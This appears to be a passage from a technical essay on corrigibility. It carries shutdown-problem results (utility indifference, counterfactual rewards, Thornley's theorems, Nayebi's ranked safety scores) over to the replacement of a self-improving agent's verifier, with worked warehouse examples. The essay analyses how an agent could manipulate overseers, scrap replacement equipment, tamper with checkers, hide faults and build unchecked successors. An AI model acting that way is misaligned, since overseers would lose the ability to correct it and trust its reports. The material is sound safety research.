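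An agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button might commit to doing something destructive whenever things go worse than it expected, so that the programmers press the button. Similarly, an agent under a verifier might submit dangerous proposals so that its overseers judge the verifier inadequate and replace it. Shutdown ends the manipulation, but an agent whose verifier is replaced keeps running and can do the same thing again. Overseers who routinely upgrade verifiers may not notice the pattern.

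### Attempts at repair

The agent manages the news because it treats the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help, and Arbital describes one such proposal by the researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. Their agent calculates what would happen if something outside set the button to "not pressed", even if events would normally have caused a press. The coin then has an even chance of landing heads with or without the arm, so the agent gains nothing by building it. In the warehouse, demand would be as uncertain as before.

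Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it can no longer account for real correlations between the button and other events. It might even give the actual world a probability near zero. For a verifier, one useful correlation is that overseers often replace it because they have found a bug in it. An agent that ignored this correlation would plan for a future in which they find the bug and keep the verifier anyway.

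Giving the two cases fixed weights does not solve the problem. Arbital considers an agent that gives the unpressed case a weight of 75%, whatever the real odds. This agent would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to make the relevant event one the agent cannot influence, which they call "unriggable". Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It earns a point for each such drink and loses one for asking for ID or for a mistake a human catches, but humans check only 1% of people. Judging age honestly earns it about 0.50 points per person, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99. Under the "policy counterfactual", the reward for a drink depends instead on whether the customer would have had a wristband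 if the robot had checked every ID, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands.

The suggester-verifier architecture already has a fallback policy, which could serve as the default policy, as checking every ID did. The designers could score the agent by whichever verifier the overseers would have chosen if the agent had only ever taken fallback actions. This might work when the verifier's approval is the reward. It does not make an agent neutral about a verifier that acts as a gate, because the real verifier still determines which plans go ahead. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the method is unsuitable where humans want actual control over the agent, and an authorised replacement is meant to give them that control.

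Another of their methods, "effective disbelief", gives the agent a constant reward if some unriggable event happens, so that it acts as if the event were impossible. This could suit a shutdown, but an agent that got a constant reward after its verifier was replaced would have no reason to do its job well from then on.

That leaves corrective rewards as the method best suited to an agent that keeps working, but Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the corrective term is not stable, because an agent would not expect to gain or lose anything by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new situation. If the designers subtracted 99% of it, the warehouse agent would expect 10.14 after getting the looser verifier, 10.07 after the stricter one and 10 if nothing changed. An agent that could influence whether the replacement happened would then have a small incentive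 to bring it about.

Armstrong later tried a variant called stratified indifference in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*. A follow-up, *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*, concedes that the variant does not do what he intended, at least in some situations. In the follow-up's example, the agent cannot affect which of two utility functions the humans choose or which one is easier to satisfy, but it can affect whether the two coincide.

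### Indifference or sensible bets

These problems may be impossible to remove completely. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that two attractive conditions, weak indifference and sane pure bets, conflict. Weak indifference requires the agent to prefer action A to action B if A is better both when the event happens and when it does not, regardless of how the two actions affect the chance of the event. Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer A if both actions make the event equally likely and A has the higher expected utility.

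The original proof concerns bets on a war between two countries, but the same numbers can be applied to replacing a verifier. Suppose the warehouse agent can send its overseers a worrying report, which makes a replacement 90% likely, or a reassuring one, which makes it 10% likely. The agent must also write its next planner for either the old verifier or the new one.

| Report | Planner suits | Value if old verifier stays | Value if replaced | Expected value |
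|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | Old | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Worrying | New | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reassuring | Old | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reassuring | New | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Under sane betting, the agent prefers the planner for the new verifier after a worrying report, by 0.8 to 0.1, and the planner for the old one after a reassuring report, by the same margin. Weak indifference compares the values column by column. The worrying report is better in both columns with a planner for the old verifier, and the reassuring report is better in both with a planner for the new one. The agent's preferences are therefore circular: it prefers worrying–new to worrying–old, worrying–old to reassuring–old, reassuring–old to reassuring–new, and reassuring–new to worrying–new. The proof extends to any utility function that does not value every outcome equally.

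Soares and colleagues' agent avoids the circle by accepting bad bets. According to the proof, it would take a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is almost certain.

This flaw is more serious for an agent under a verifier. After a shutdown, an agent has little left to do, so it would rarely need to plan around a button press. But the value of much of a self-improving agent's long-term work depends on which verifier it will have. Even if the overseers had announced a new proof format for next month, an indifferent agent would keep building its library of proofs in the old one.

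The conflict matters less if one of the conditions was a mistake. A commenter on the proof argues that sane pure bets is too strong, using the example of an AI meant to improve human intelligence. It can run careful studies with human cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence faster and makes people never want to shut the AI down. If both options make a shutdown almost impossible, the condition favours the virus. An agent could likewise keep its verifier from being replaced by being reliable or by making its overseers lose interest in checking, and the condition would not distinguish between the two. The proof concludes only that a solution must break at least one of the conditions, preferably in limited and predictable ways.

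### When the agent makes the change itself

Since f covers only the event that the designers specify, they might extend that event to include replacements by the agent itself. Tampering would then bring no net gain either. But an agent that can edit its own code may be able to replace its verifier with certainty, which would leave f undefined. Calculating E[U_N | the old verifier stays; a₁] requires dividing by the probability that the old verifier stays, which is zero if a₁ is certain to replace it.

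Any working program would need a rule for this case, and that rule would determine what the agent does. If the program set f to zero, the agent would get the full 14 from a looser verifier and install it. If the program set only the missing expectation to zero, f would be −14 and the agent would never replace its verifier, even if the overseers asked it to.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), the shutdown signal travels along a wire and passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it. That chance keeps the conditional expectation defined. Armstrong says the chance could be set to zero, but that this might interfere with how the AI computes counterfactuals. The device works if the wire is the only route to a shutdown, but an agent that rewrites its own code need not send anything down the wire.

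Designers could try to force every replacement through such a device. But if the device blocked one replacement in a million, the agent would choose its actions entirely for the sake of that one case. It would prepare for the installation to fail even while installing a new verifier that was almost certain to work.

### Compensation without an end

In the three-step model, the agent needs f only once. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent with more steps needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, or sequence of actions and observations so far. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are over a million partial histories after ten steps. A real agent would calculate the terms only when it needed them, but it would have to keep calculating them for as long as anyone might replace its verifier.

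Armstrong gives a rule for repeated changes. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, its overall utility becomes

U = v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u) + C

where u → v means that the change goes through, u → u means that the random device blocks it permanently, and C is the sum of earlier corrections. For a verifier, u and v are both U_N. Suppose the overseers install the looser verifier, which adds −4 to the agent's account. Later they replace it with a strict one, and the agent's expectation falls from 14 to 9, so the agent receives +5. Its total is 9 + 5 − 4 = 10, as it was at the start. *Indifference multiple changes multiple agents* extends the approach to several agents, each indifferent to changes in the others' reward functions as well as its own.

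These sums depend on long-range estimates that nobody can check. After the first replacement, the agent will never find out whether the old verifier would have given it 10. Armstrong's rule also requires the utility functions, or at least the utility the agent can achieve, to be bounded. Without a bound, the expected value of an endless future could be infinite under both verifiers, and the difference between them would be meaningless.

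A self-improving agent may also be able to rewrite the part of itself that makes the estimates. If it expected its verifier to be replaced, it could increase its compensation by making that part overestimate what the old verifier would have allowed. The designers would have to protect the estimator as well as the verifier.

*Arbital* identifies a related difficulty with Armstrong's original version. If the agent recalculates its compensation as it goes, it may disapprove of its future selves, which will use different figures. If it anticipates the recalculation, the compensation cancels any damage the agent does to its own performance after the switch, so the agent has no reason to keep the switch working.

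*Corrigibility Transformation* gives the agent the option of refusing any update without penalty. It rewards each action immediately with the long-run value the agent predicts for that action if it refuses the update, which avoids keeping a running account. The agent gets this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting, so it has no reason to use any resources to prevent updates.

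The basic method assumes that refusing would be best for the original goal. The paper allows for exceptions, such as an update that also improves the agent's capabilities, and in those cases uses the value of refusing or accepting, whichever is higher. A looser verifier seems to be such an exception. But if the reward includes the 14 that the agent expects from accepting, the agent again has a reason to persuade its overseers to offer the looser verifier. The basic method would avoid this by valuing every plan as though the agent would refuse the offer.

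### The price of neutrality

Even if all of this worked, the agent would not care which verifier it had, so it would have no reason to look after the current one or help the overseers find a better one. The agent is often in the best position to help, because it knows which of its good proposals the verifier has blocked. In the warehouse, it might know of a harmless change to the checker that would raise its expected utility from 10 to 14. Under perfect indifference, f cancels the whole gain, so the agent would not give up even 0.01 units of utility to tell anyone.

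This drawback matters less for a shutdown button, because the overseers can usually operate it without the agent's advice. But they need to know what is wrong with a verifier to replace it well.

Armstrong accepts that his method achieves only indifference. He says designers could add a preference for learning new values, which would upset the balance, though they could estimate the effect precisely. A similar preference for new verifiers would have the same problem. If the agent got a bonus of 0.5 for every replacement, it would give up as much as 0.5 to bring one about, whether or not the new verifier was good. To reward only improvements, the designers would need a reliable way to tell which verifiers are better.

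## Why an indifferent agent would not look after its verifier

An agent that will not give up anything to influence a replacement will not give up anything to keep replacement possible. Soares and colleagues proved this for a shutdown button, and their proof carries over to the equipment overseers would use to install a new verifier. The verifier itself is a harder case because the agent gains or loses from its daily work even if nobody ever replaces it. Both applications, the warehouse examples and their numbers are extrapolations from results about shutdown.

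### Any gain, at any cost after the event

Let v_N(a) be the value of a first action a, by normal utility, if nobody presses the button. Let v_S(a) be its value, by the shutdown utility, if somebody does. Theorem 6 compares two actions, a and b, such that

v_N(a) − v_N(b) = ε > 0

v_S(b) − v_S(a) = δ > 0

Action a is better than the alternative by ε if the button is not pressed and worse by δ if it is. According to the theorem, the agent prefers a no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

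By Theorem 4, the agent ranks its first actions by v_N alone, so it prefers action a by ε, whatever the value of δ. The agent even expects a to leave it better off after a press, because the compensating term rises by δ to cover the damage and by a further ε to match the case without a press.

Suppose the overseers of the warehouse load new checkers through an installer, a small computer that does nothing else. The agent could scrap the installer and use its processor for planning, which would gain 0.01. If the overseers then ordered a new checker, they would have to stop the warehouse and rebuild the system by hand, at a loss of 1,000.

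| | Keep the installer | Scrap it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if the overseers order no replacement | 10 | 10.01 |
| U_N if they order one | 14 | −986 |
| Compensation if they order one | −4 | 996.01 |
| Total if they order one | 10 | 10.01 |

The agent scraps the installer. If the chance of an order is one half, this lowers the true expectation of U_N from 12 to about −488. An agent with no compensation at all would keep the installer unless it thought the chance of an order was below about 1 in 100,000. (If the new checker were stricter, though, that agent would have a reason to stop the overseers from ordering it.)

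U_N includes the loss of 1,000 only because rebuilding by hand disrupts the warehouse. If the overseers gave up and left the old checker in place, U_N might include no loss at all, although they would have lost control over which checker the agent runs under. The designers could add a separate function, as U_S, that penalizes the agent severely when a replacement fails, but Theorem 6 would apply to that function too. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Even if U_S penalizes the agent whenever the machinery fails to stop safely after the shutdown button is pressed, the agent will not spend any time or computing power on making the machinery stop.

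Soares and colleagues think this failure is harder to fix than the agent's habit of managing the news. They want the agent to pass its shutdown behaviour on to successors and otherwise to maximise U_N, but an agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser before a press has to take the extra ε. The agent must therefore be willing to give up some U_N to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and they do not know how much. If it were willing to give up any amount, it might use up resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They say that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure but still leads the agent to take bad gambles. The problem remains relevant because Nayebi (2026) still uses Soares and colleagues' five desiderata to define corrigibility.

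### Parts worth reusing

By Theorem 6, the agent leaves the installer alone when scrapping it would leave the agent worse off, which is what the overseers want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how little it takes to change the agent's choice. In its games, an AI system may have the wrong reward function. Its designers have hard-coded it to shut down on request, but only in certain "button states", which it can avoid. To make it indifferent, they reward it for shutting down with the amount it would have expected to get by carrying on from the button state.

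In one game, avoiding the button state slightly lowers the system's reward, so the system passes through that state and lets the human shut it down. The human can then get a positive result on average. In the other game, the system can slightly raise its reward by avoiding the button state, for instance because it finds another use for the button's physical or computational resources, so it does. In the 5% of cases where its reward function is wrong and the stakes are high, the human loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The human can never win more than 2, so no strategy gives a positive expected result. Carey calls this form of indifference brittle and says there is no particular reason to expect that avoiding the button state would lower the reward rather than raise it.

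The installer would be just as precarious. If its processor is worth 0.02 to the planner and removing it takes robot time worth 0.03, the agent leaves it in place. If faster robots can remove it in time worth only 0.01, the agent removes it. The overseers' control would then depend on the value of the robot time needed to remove the installer.

Suppose the designers extended the compensation to everyday rejections, so that whenever the checker blocked a plan, they credited the agent with whatever the agent estimated the plan would have earned. The agent would lose nothing from a rejection, so it would have no reason to evade the checker. But it would also have no reason to preserve the computer that runs the checker, and would dismantle it as soon as the parts were worth slightly more than the work of taking it apart. The agent would also stop searching for proofs, since it would get the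 same credit without them.

Carey considers setting the reward for shutdown equal to what the system would get by avoiding shutdown. The system is then exactly indifferent, so its preferences often do not determine what it does. Having it defer to the human whenever it is indifferent does not help much, because it would be indifferent whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and so would hardly ever act on its own judgement. He would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify, in a system with "some small incentive" to keep it. In the warehouse, a reward of 0.05 for a working installer would outweigh the 0.02 that the installer's processor is worth, but not a later use of the processor worth 0.06.

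### What indifference does guarantee

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) set out conditions under which an indifferent agent does remain under control. In their model, the agent makes a first decision, the human either requests shutdown or doesn't, the agent makes a second decision, and shutdown then succeeds or fails. They separate the second decision from the result because an agent may try to obey and fail, for example if its first decision created subagents that keep running.

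They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Here H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down, and "do" means that something outside the model sets the request, whatever the circumstances.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent continue is worth less to them than stopping it.
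- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off, in expectation, than a neutral level of utility. This prevents the agent from making itself indispensable.

Weak shutdown instructability relaxes only the first requirement. The agent must obey requests that the human might actually make, but it need not obey in situations where the human would never make one. Suppose the overseers replace the checker only during an annual audit, and the agent connects the installer only that week. The agent meets the weak standard for replacements, but if the overseers changed their habits and ordered a new checker outside audit week, they would find the installer disconnected.

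Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable agent, given a suitable penalty for failing to shut down, under four conditions:

1. Every first decision that is best for the agent's normal goal, assuming no request, leaves the human vigilant.
2. After every such decision, the agent still has some way to obey whatever requests come.
3. A request and its absence both have a positive probability, whatever the agent does.
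4. Shutdown never leaves the human below the neutral level in expectation.

The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. It requires that an agent pursuing U_N never happens to destroy its own ability to obey, but under Theorem 6 it has no reason to avoid doing so. If the agent can build a successor that accepts new verifiers and is worth 10, or one that ignores them and is worth 10.01, it builds the second. The agent then cannot make the successor comply when the overseers order a replacement, so a larger penalty does not help. Carey and Everitt likewise conclude that indifferent agents, because they do not prepare for a shutdown request, may build subagents that resist correction.

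Their worked counterexample violates the first condition. The human wants to shut the AI down half the time, and requests shutdown whenever they want it unless the AI manipulates them. An indifferent AI manipulates them because this maximizes its normal reward, and then obeys whatever request it gets. The human's expected utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down.

Carey and Everitt also analyse causal indifference, a form of the counterfactual repair that Taylor worked on. It scores an action by adding its value if something outside prevents the request to its value if something outside forces the request, so a disaster in the second case counts in full. With the numbers in the table, keeping the installer scores 10 + 14 = 24, and scrapping it scores 10.01 − 986 = −975.99. Because causal indifference needs only some obedient policy to exist, they conclude that it prevents the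 agent from building successors that resist correction. However, the agent still manipulates the human in the counterexample.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) claims to satisfy all five desiderata, including the one about successors, with a safety layer that transforms the agent's utility function. His main example is closer to replacing a verifier than to a shutdown, because the agent keeps working after the correction. The agent runs a car factory, and the public can press a button that makes petrol cars unprofitable. In simulations without the layer, the agent builds nine cars at a time instead of ten and uses the spare capacity to lobby for delaying the button press. Holtman proves that, for a general model of agents, the layer works as intended in a large set of "non-hostile universes". Agents with the layer have an incentive to protect its key parts, but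 he warns that hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break those parts.

Carey and Everitt group Holtman's design with other forms of utility indifference and say that no algorithm yet fully satisfies Soares and colleagues' informal definition of corrigibility. This may be compatible with the claim that Holtman's design meets the five desiderata, since the informal definition is broader. Holtman also points to one of his later papers, in which an agent meets all five but is still less corrigible than he would like.

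### Equipment in daily use

Carey and Everitt object that an indifferent agent need not preserve "a shutdown apparatus that is only used during shutdown". The same objection applies to the installer, which is used only during replacement. It would also apply to a computer for testing new checkers, or to the passwords needed to install them. It does not apply to the checker, which handles every proposal the agent makes.

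By the counterpart of Theorem 5, the indifferent agent plans like a U_N-maximiser that expects to keep its old verifier. It therefore takes into account everything the verifier does for U_N from day to day. Compensation for replacement does not change the value of that everyday work, so the agent may have a good reason to look after its verifier even though it does not care whether the overseers replace it.

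Suppose the agent proposes 100 planners a year, and five of them contain bugs that would each reduce its utility by 2. The checker blocks all five, which saves 10 units of utility. It also blocks 20 good planners worth 0.1 each, and running it uses 1 more unit, so its net value to the agent is 7 a year. The agent would therefore repair the checker after a breakdown and protect it from power cuts. If the proposer improves until only one planner in 100 has such a bug, the checker prevents a loss of 2 but still causes a loss of 3, and the agent would do better without it.

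Now suppose the checker also limits the risk of injuring workers, and U_N counts only deliveries. If the limit blocks ten more planners a year, each worth 0.3, the agent loses 3 and gains nothing. With the original bug rate, the whole checker is still worth 4, so an agent that could only keep or scrap all of it would keep it. An agent that could edit the checker would remove the limit and keep the search for bugs.

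Designers might therefore combine the two checks so tightly that removing one breaks the other. The limit would then be as safe from removal as the bug check, but only until the agent would lose less by writing its own bug checker than by keeping the limit. An agent whose main skill is rewriting software might reach that point soon.

The agent's self-interest does not protect the verifier in the cases where the overseers most need its checks. U_N is only the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals, and some of the verifier's most valuable rejections may be of plans that score well because U_N is wrong. Each of those rejections lowers the agent's score under U_N. A shutdown button has a similar purpose, since it is there, as Carey puts it, in case all other assurances have failed.

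The same bias would affect how the agent handles faults. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell its programmers about them. The warehouse agent would immediately report a fault that made the checker reject valid proofs, but it would not spend any computing time reporting one that made the checker ignore the injury limit, because it would gain from that fault. Since the overseers would regularly receive reports of the first kind of fault, they might assume the agent would also report the second.

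The suggester-verifier architecture does give the agent a stronger reason to keep its checker running. Without a valid proof, the agent takes the fallback action, so if the checker stopped working, the agent could do nothing else. A shutdown button would give the agent a similar reason if the agent could act only while somebody held the button down. But the agent needs only the checker's approval, and a program that approved everything would provide that more reliably. The design protects the checker against accidents and wear, but not against an agent that can replace it with such a program.

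### Successors without a verifier

An agent can also leave its verifier intact and move the work elsewhere. Suppose the warehouse opens a second building and the agent writes the software that will control its robots. Connecting this software to the checker would slow it down slightly, reducing the agent's utility by 0.01. If the agent sees no benefit to offset that loss, it leaves out the connection. The original checker still has all its code, passes every test and examines everything the original agent proposes, but nothing checks the program running the robots in the second building.

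The frozen checker might approve the controller. In the suggester-verifier architecture, starting the controller is an action like any other, so it requires a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. Such a proof could exist for a simple controller that sends robots along fixed routes. The Löbian obstacle would mainly apply if the controller relied on the same kind of proofs as the agent. A checker that inspected only the agent's edits to its own code would not examine the controller.

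Soares and colleagues' theorem and the point about daily use together suggest what an indifferent agent would build into a successor.

| Component | Value to U_N if no replacement comes | Would the agent include it? |
|---|---|---|
| A check for bugs | Positive if it prevents more loss than it causes | Yes, in that case |
| A limit the agent sees only as a cost | Negative | No |
| An installer for new verifiers | Slightly negative | No |

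A successor could therefore have an excellent verifier that its overseers could not replace. Arbital sets a higher standard for shutdown, under which the AI should want to keep its shutdown function, preserve it in its successors, and add one if it notices that it has none.

How the agent makes its successors could matter more than its attitude to verifiers. If the easiest method is to copy all its own code, the copy will include the checker and the installer, and leaving them out would take extra work. This is like Carey's game in which avoiding the button carries a small penalty. If the agent writes each successor from scratch, every safety component takes extra work, so the small penalty applies to including them instead. Carey points out that his two games can also describe a system that may remove the actuators it would use to shut itself down. He concludes that, on this reading, his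 version of indifference does not make the system preserve its shutdown behaviour in subagents.

Building a successor is only one way an agent can make a later correction ineffective. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* warns that an agent pursuing its normal goal until somebody presses the button might build child agents that resist shutdown, or make commitments that leave it less able to change course afterwards. The warehouse agent would sign a five-year contract promising customers planners certified by the current checker if it gained anything at all by doing so. The overseers could then install a new checker only by breaking the contract.

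Requiring a proof that the verifier will survive does not prevent any of this, because the verifier does survive. The designers would have to require that every program the agent starts, and every program those programs start, sends its own proposals to a verifier that the overseers can replace. They could also monitor how many proposals the verifier receives, since a fall might mean that decisions are being made elsewhere. But if the agent expected them to shut down an unchecked successor, it would have a reason to keep sending routine proposals to the old verifier, because the compensation covers only the verifier's replacement and not the loss of the successor.

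## Other preference designs for keeping an agent neutral or protective

Utility indifference lets the agent rank every outcome, then adjusts the utilities so that replacing the verifier doesn't change the agent's total. Later proposals for the shutdown problem change the preferences themselves. One leaves some outcomes unranked, another puts access to the switch ahead of the task, and a third adds a penalty for letting the means of correction decay. Their designers were addressing shutdown or changes of goal, so the verifier versions and warehouse numbers below are extrapolations.

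### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem concerns a situation in which the agent has three options. It can leave the shutdown button alone, try to make a press less likely, or try to make one more likely. Its choice changes the chance of a press but not what happens after a press or without one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by David Thorstad, lists six assumptions about the agent:

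1. Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
4. It does not care how probability is divided among outcomes it is indifferent between.
5. It predicts what it will do at the next step and uses the prediction to value its present options.
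6. Other things being equal, it does not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the future it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the future it expects with one.

The argument does not seem to depend on the agent stopping after the button is pressed, so it can also apply to an authorised replacement of the verifier. The warehouse agent would then push for a looser verifier and obstruct a stricter one, as it does without compensation.

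Interfering usually uses up resources, but Thornley also proved that patient agents will give them up. In his example, an agent that would give up 50 discovered facts now for 101 at the next step would also give up 50 to avoid being shut down before that step. A better verifier can bring benefits at every later step, so a patient self-improving agent might give up a lot to get one.

Another of his theorems shows why designers cannot easily choose preferences that keep the agent neutral. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each. There are then 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are transitive and complete (it can compare any two outcomes), it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. If we replace facts with good planners and the two lengths with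 two checkers, the agent would care which checker it had in at least 30 of the 36 comparisons.

Utility indifference avoids this result by violating the first assumption. Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness.

### What a request changes

Thorstad argues that we can infer little from the theorem about how an agent would respond to an actual request. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down.

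He adds an earlier step in which a human may make that request. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so the agent may expect to do better by stopping. The request also becomes part of the agent's history, so an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent between complying and resisting, which violates the sixth assumption. To show that the agent would still resist, we have to assume that it is badly confused about human preferences or mostly unconcerned with them.

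Thornley's partial reply is that designers cannot be confident of training a general aversion to manipulation, because an agent might learn to avoid only the methods it met in training. For example, an agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy. Thorstad answers that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

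His objection is weaker for verifiers. An urgent order to shut down suggests that something has gone badly wrong, but a notice that a stricter checker will arrive on Monday may not. Much of the interference would also happen before any request. For example, an agent that withholds proofs to make its checker look needlessly strict is influencing a decision that the overseers have not yet made. Concern for their wishes might still restrain the agent, but they would not yet have said whether they want the checker replaced.

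### Comparing only futures of the same length

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of action of the same length. It prefers five facts to four whether its life is short or long, but has no preference between a short life and a long one. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the long life if somebody added one more fact to it, while this agent would still have no preference.

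When it must choose between lengths, the agent chooses at random. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose 2026 work Thorstad describes, train agents towards this behaviour in small grid worlds where they collect coins. They use two scores. The first, neutrality, measures how evenly a policy π spreads its chances over the possible lengths l:

Neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(L = l | π) log₂ Pr(L = l | π)

The second, usefulness, compares the coins C that the agent collects with the most it could expect to collect in the same time:

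Usefulness(π) = Σ Pr(L = l | π) · E(C | L = l, π) / E(C | L = l, π*ₗ)

Here π*ₗ is the best policy for length l. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

Thorstad mainly objects that an agent can score perfectly on usefulness while collecting far fewer coins than it could. Suppose a game yields one coin if it ends early and 100 if the agent presses a button that extends it. An ordinary agent extends the game and gets 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and gets 50.5 on average, but its usefulness score is still perfect because it collects the most coins possible for each game length. The loss grows without limit as the designers add coins to the longer game.

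Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. A defender could add that the agent gives up only the gains from extending its own life, and that the overseers can extend its life when they see a reason to. This defence is weaker for a verifier, because the overseers often need the agent's help to choose a better one.

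### Comparing only futures under the same verifier

The natural counterpart for verifiers is an agent that prefers one future to another only if the same verifier is in force at every step of both. It would prefer 10 to 9 under the old verifier and 14 to 13 under the looser one, but have no preference between 10 under the old verifier and 14 under the looser one.

Suppose influencing the overseers lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 whichever verifier they choose. The agent would then get 9.9 instead of 10, or 13.9 instead of 14, with no gain to make up for the loss. If the designers also make the agent compare gambles one verifier at a time, it leaves the overseers alone. Unlike utility indifference, this design also covers tampering, because a future with no verifier counts as a future under a different verifier.

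Random choice is less suitable for a verifier than for a shutdown button. An agent with the highest possible neutrality score would choose each available option equally often, including having no verifier. Resisting shutdown usually takes some effort, which gives a same-length agent a reason not to resist. But an agent that rewrites itself every day could leave out its verifier with no extra work, so it would sometimes do so by chance.

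The larger difficulty is deciding when two verifiers are the same. Anyone can count the steps in a history, but designers could compare verifiers in several ways:

| Two verifiers are the same if they | Problem |
|---|---|
| Have identical code | A corrected typing error creates a new verifier |
| Accept exactly the same proofs | No program can check this in general |
| Agree on a fixed set of tests | The agent can prefer a laxer verifier that passes the tests |

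If the definition of "the same checker" is too strict, the agent loses preferences that it needs. Suppose one option leads to a future worth 10 under version 1.0 of the checker, and another leads to a future worth nothing under version 1.0.1, which differs only in a comment. The agent would have no preference between them because it would treat the two versions as different checkers. If the definition is too loose, the agent can look for the laxest checker that counts as the same, so it again has an incentive to tamper.

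Repeated replacements make the problem worse by multiplying the cases the agent must keep apart. With three possible checkers and ten annual reviews, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, and the agent could compare futures only within a single sequence. An agent that might be shut down at any of the ten reviews, or not at all, has only eleven cases. Letting the agent compare any futures that end with the same checker would reduce the 59,049 cases to three, but an agent that expected to end up with the strict checker would then have a reason to delay the switch to it, since it could do more in the meantime.

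The agent also would not look after its verifier. A broken verifier accepts different proofs from a working one, so under the second definition it is a different verifier, and the agent would not prefer the future in which it had made the repair.

### Putting access before the task

Designers can also rank some considerations above others, so that no gain on a lower one makes up for a loss on a higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) advocates both this kind of ranking and incomplete preferences.

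In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi builds an agent around five scores, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for human approval, and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for side effects, calculated from a set of auxiliary measures.
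5. The task: a score that always lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. Nayebi's conditions keep the weights far enough apart that the task score cannot override the safety scores. For example, α₄ must exceed 2Bα₅/|c_min|, where c_min can be read as the smallest side-effect penalty that has to outweigh the task. If B is 1 and that penalty is 0.01, weights of 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy all the conditions.

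Suppose the second score covers the installer for new checkers. If the agent scrapped a working installer, it would lose 203 points and could gain at most 2 from the task. The agent would therefore keep the installer, whereas by Theorem 6 an indifferent agent would scrap it for any gain at all.

An authorised upgrade would not lower this score, as long as the installer still worked afterwards. But if the designers prioritised keeping the present checker, the effect would depend on how they measured change. An earlier version of Nayebi's design compares the result of an action with the present state of the world, while the later version compares it with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

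Suppose the overseers have a 50% chance of replacing the checker if the agent does nothing. Obstructing them cuts that chance to 10%, and reporting a real fault in the checker raises it to 90%.

| The agent's conduct | Chance that the old checker stays | Penalty compared with the present | Penalty compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Obstructs the overseers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
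| Reports the fault | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If the agent compares outcomes with the present, obstruction ranks best, so it would resist authorised upgrades. If it compares them with what would happen if it did nothing, it would let the overseers decide, but it would still treat an honest fault report as no better than obstruction. The truthfulness score would not make it report the fault, because it can avoid saying anything false by staying silent.

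Nayebi includes a measure of this kind for the agent's values. It discourages the agent from changing its five scores or their weights, and from getting humans to change them. That is sensible if the scores are right, but it would also discourage the agent from pointing out a mistake in them.

The later method has a drawback for the installer as well. If the installer is wearing out and will fail unless somebody repairs it, the method penalizes the agent for repairing it but not for letting it fail, because the installer would have broken without the agent's help. The earlier method would reward the repair. Designers might therefore compare the installer with its present state and the checker with what would happen if the agent did nothing.

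### Guarantees over many steps

Nayebi's one-step theorem is exact, but a self-improving agent takes many steps. For a run of T rounds, he bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step:

Pr(failure) ≤ ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε combines errors in learning and planning, C depends on the weights, and γ is the discount factor.

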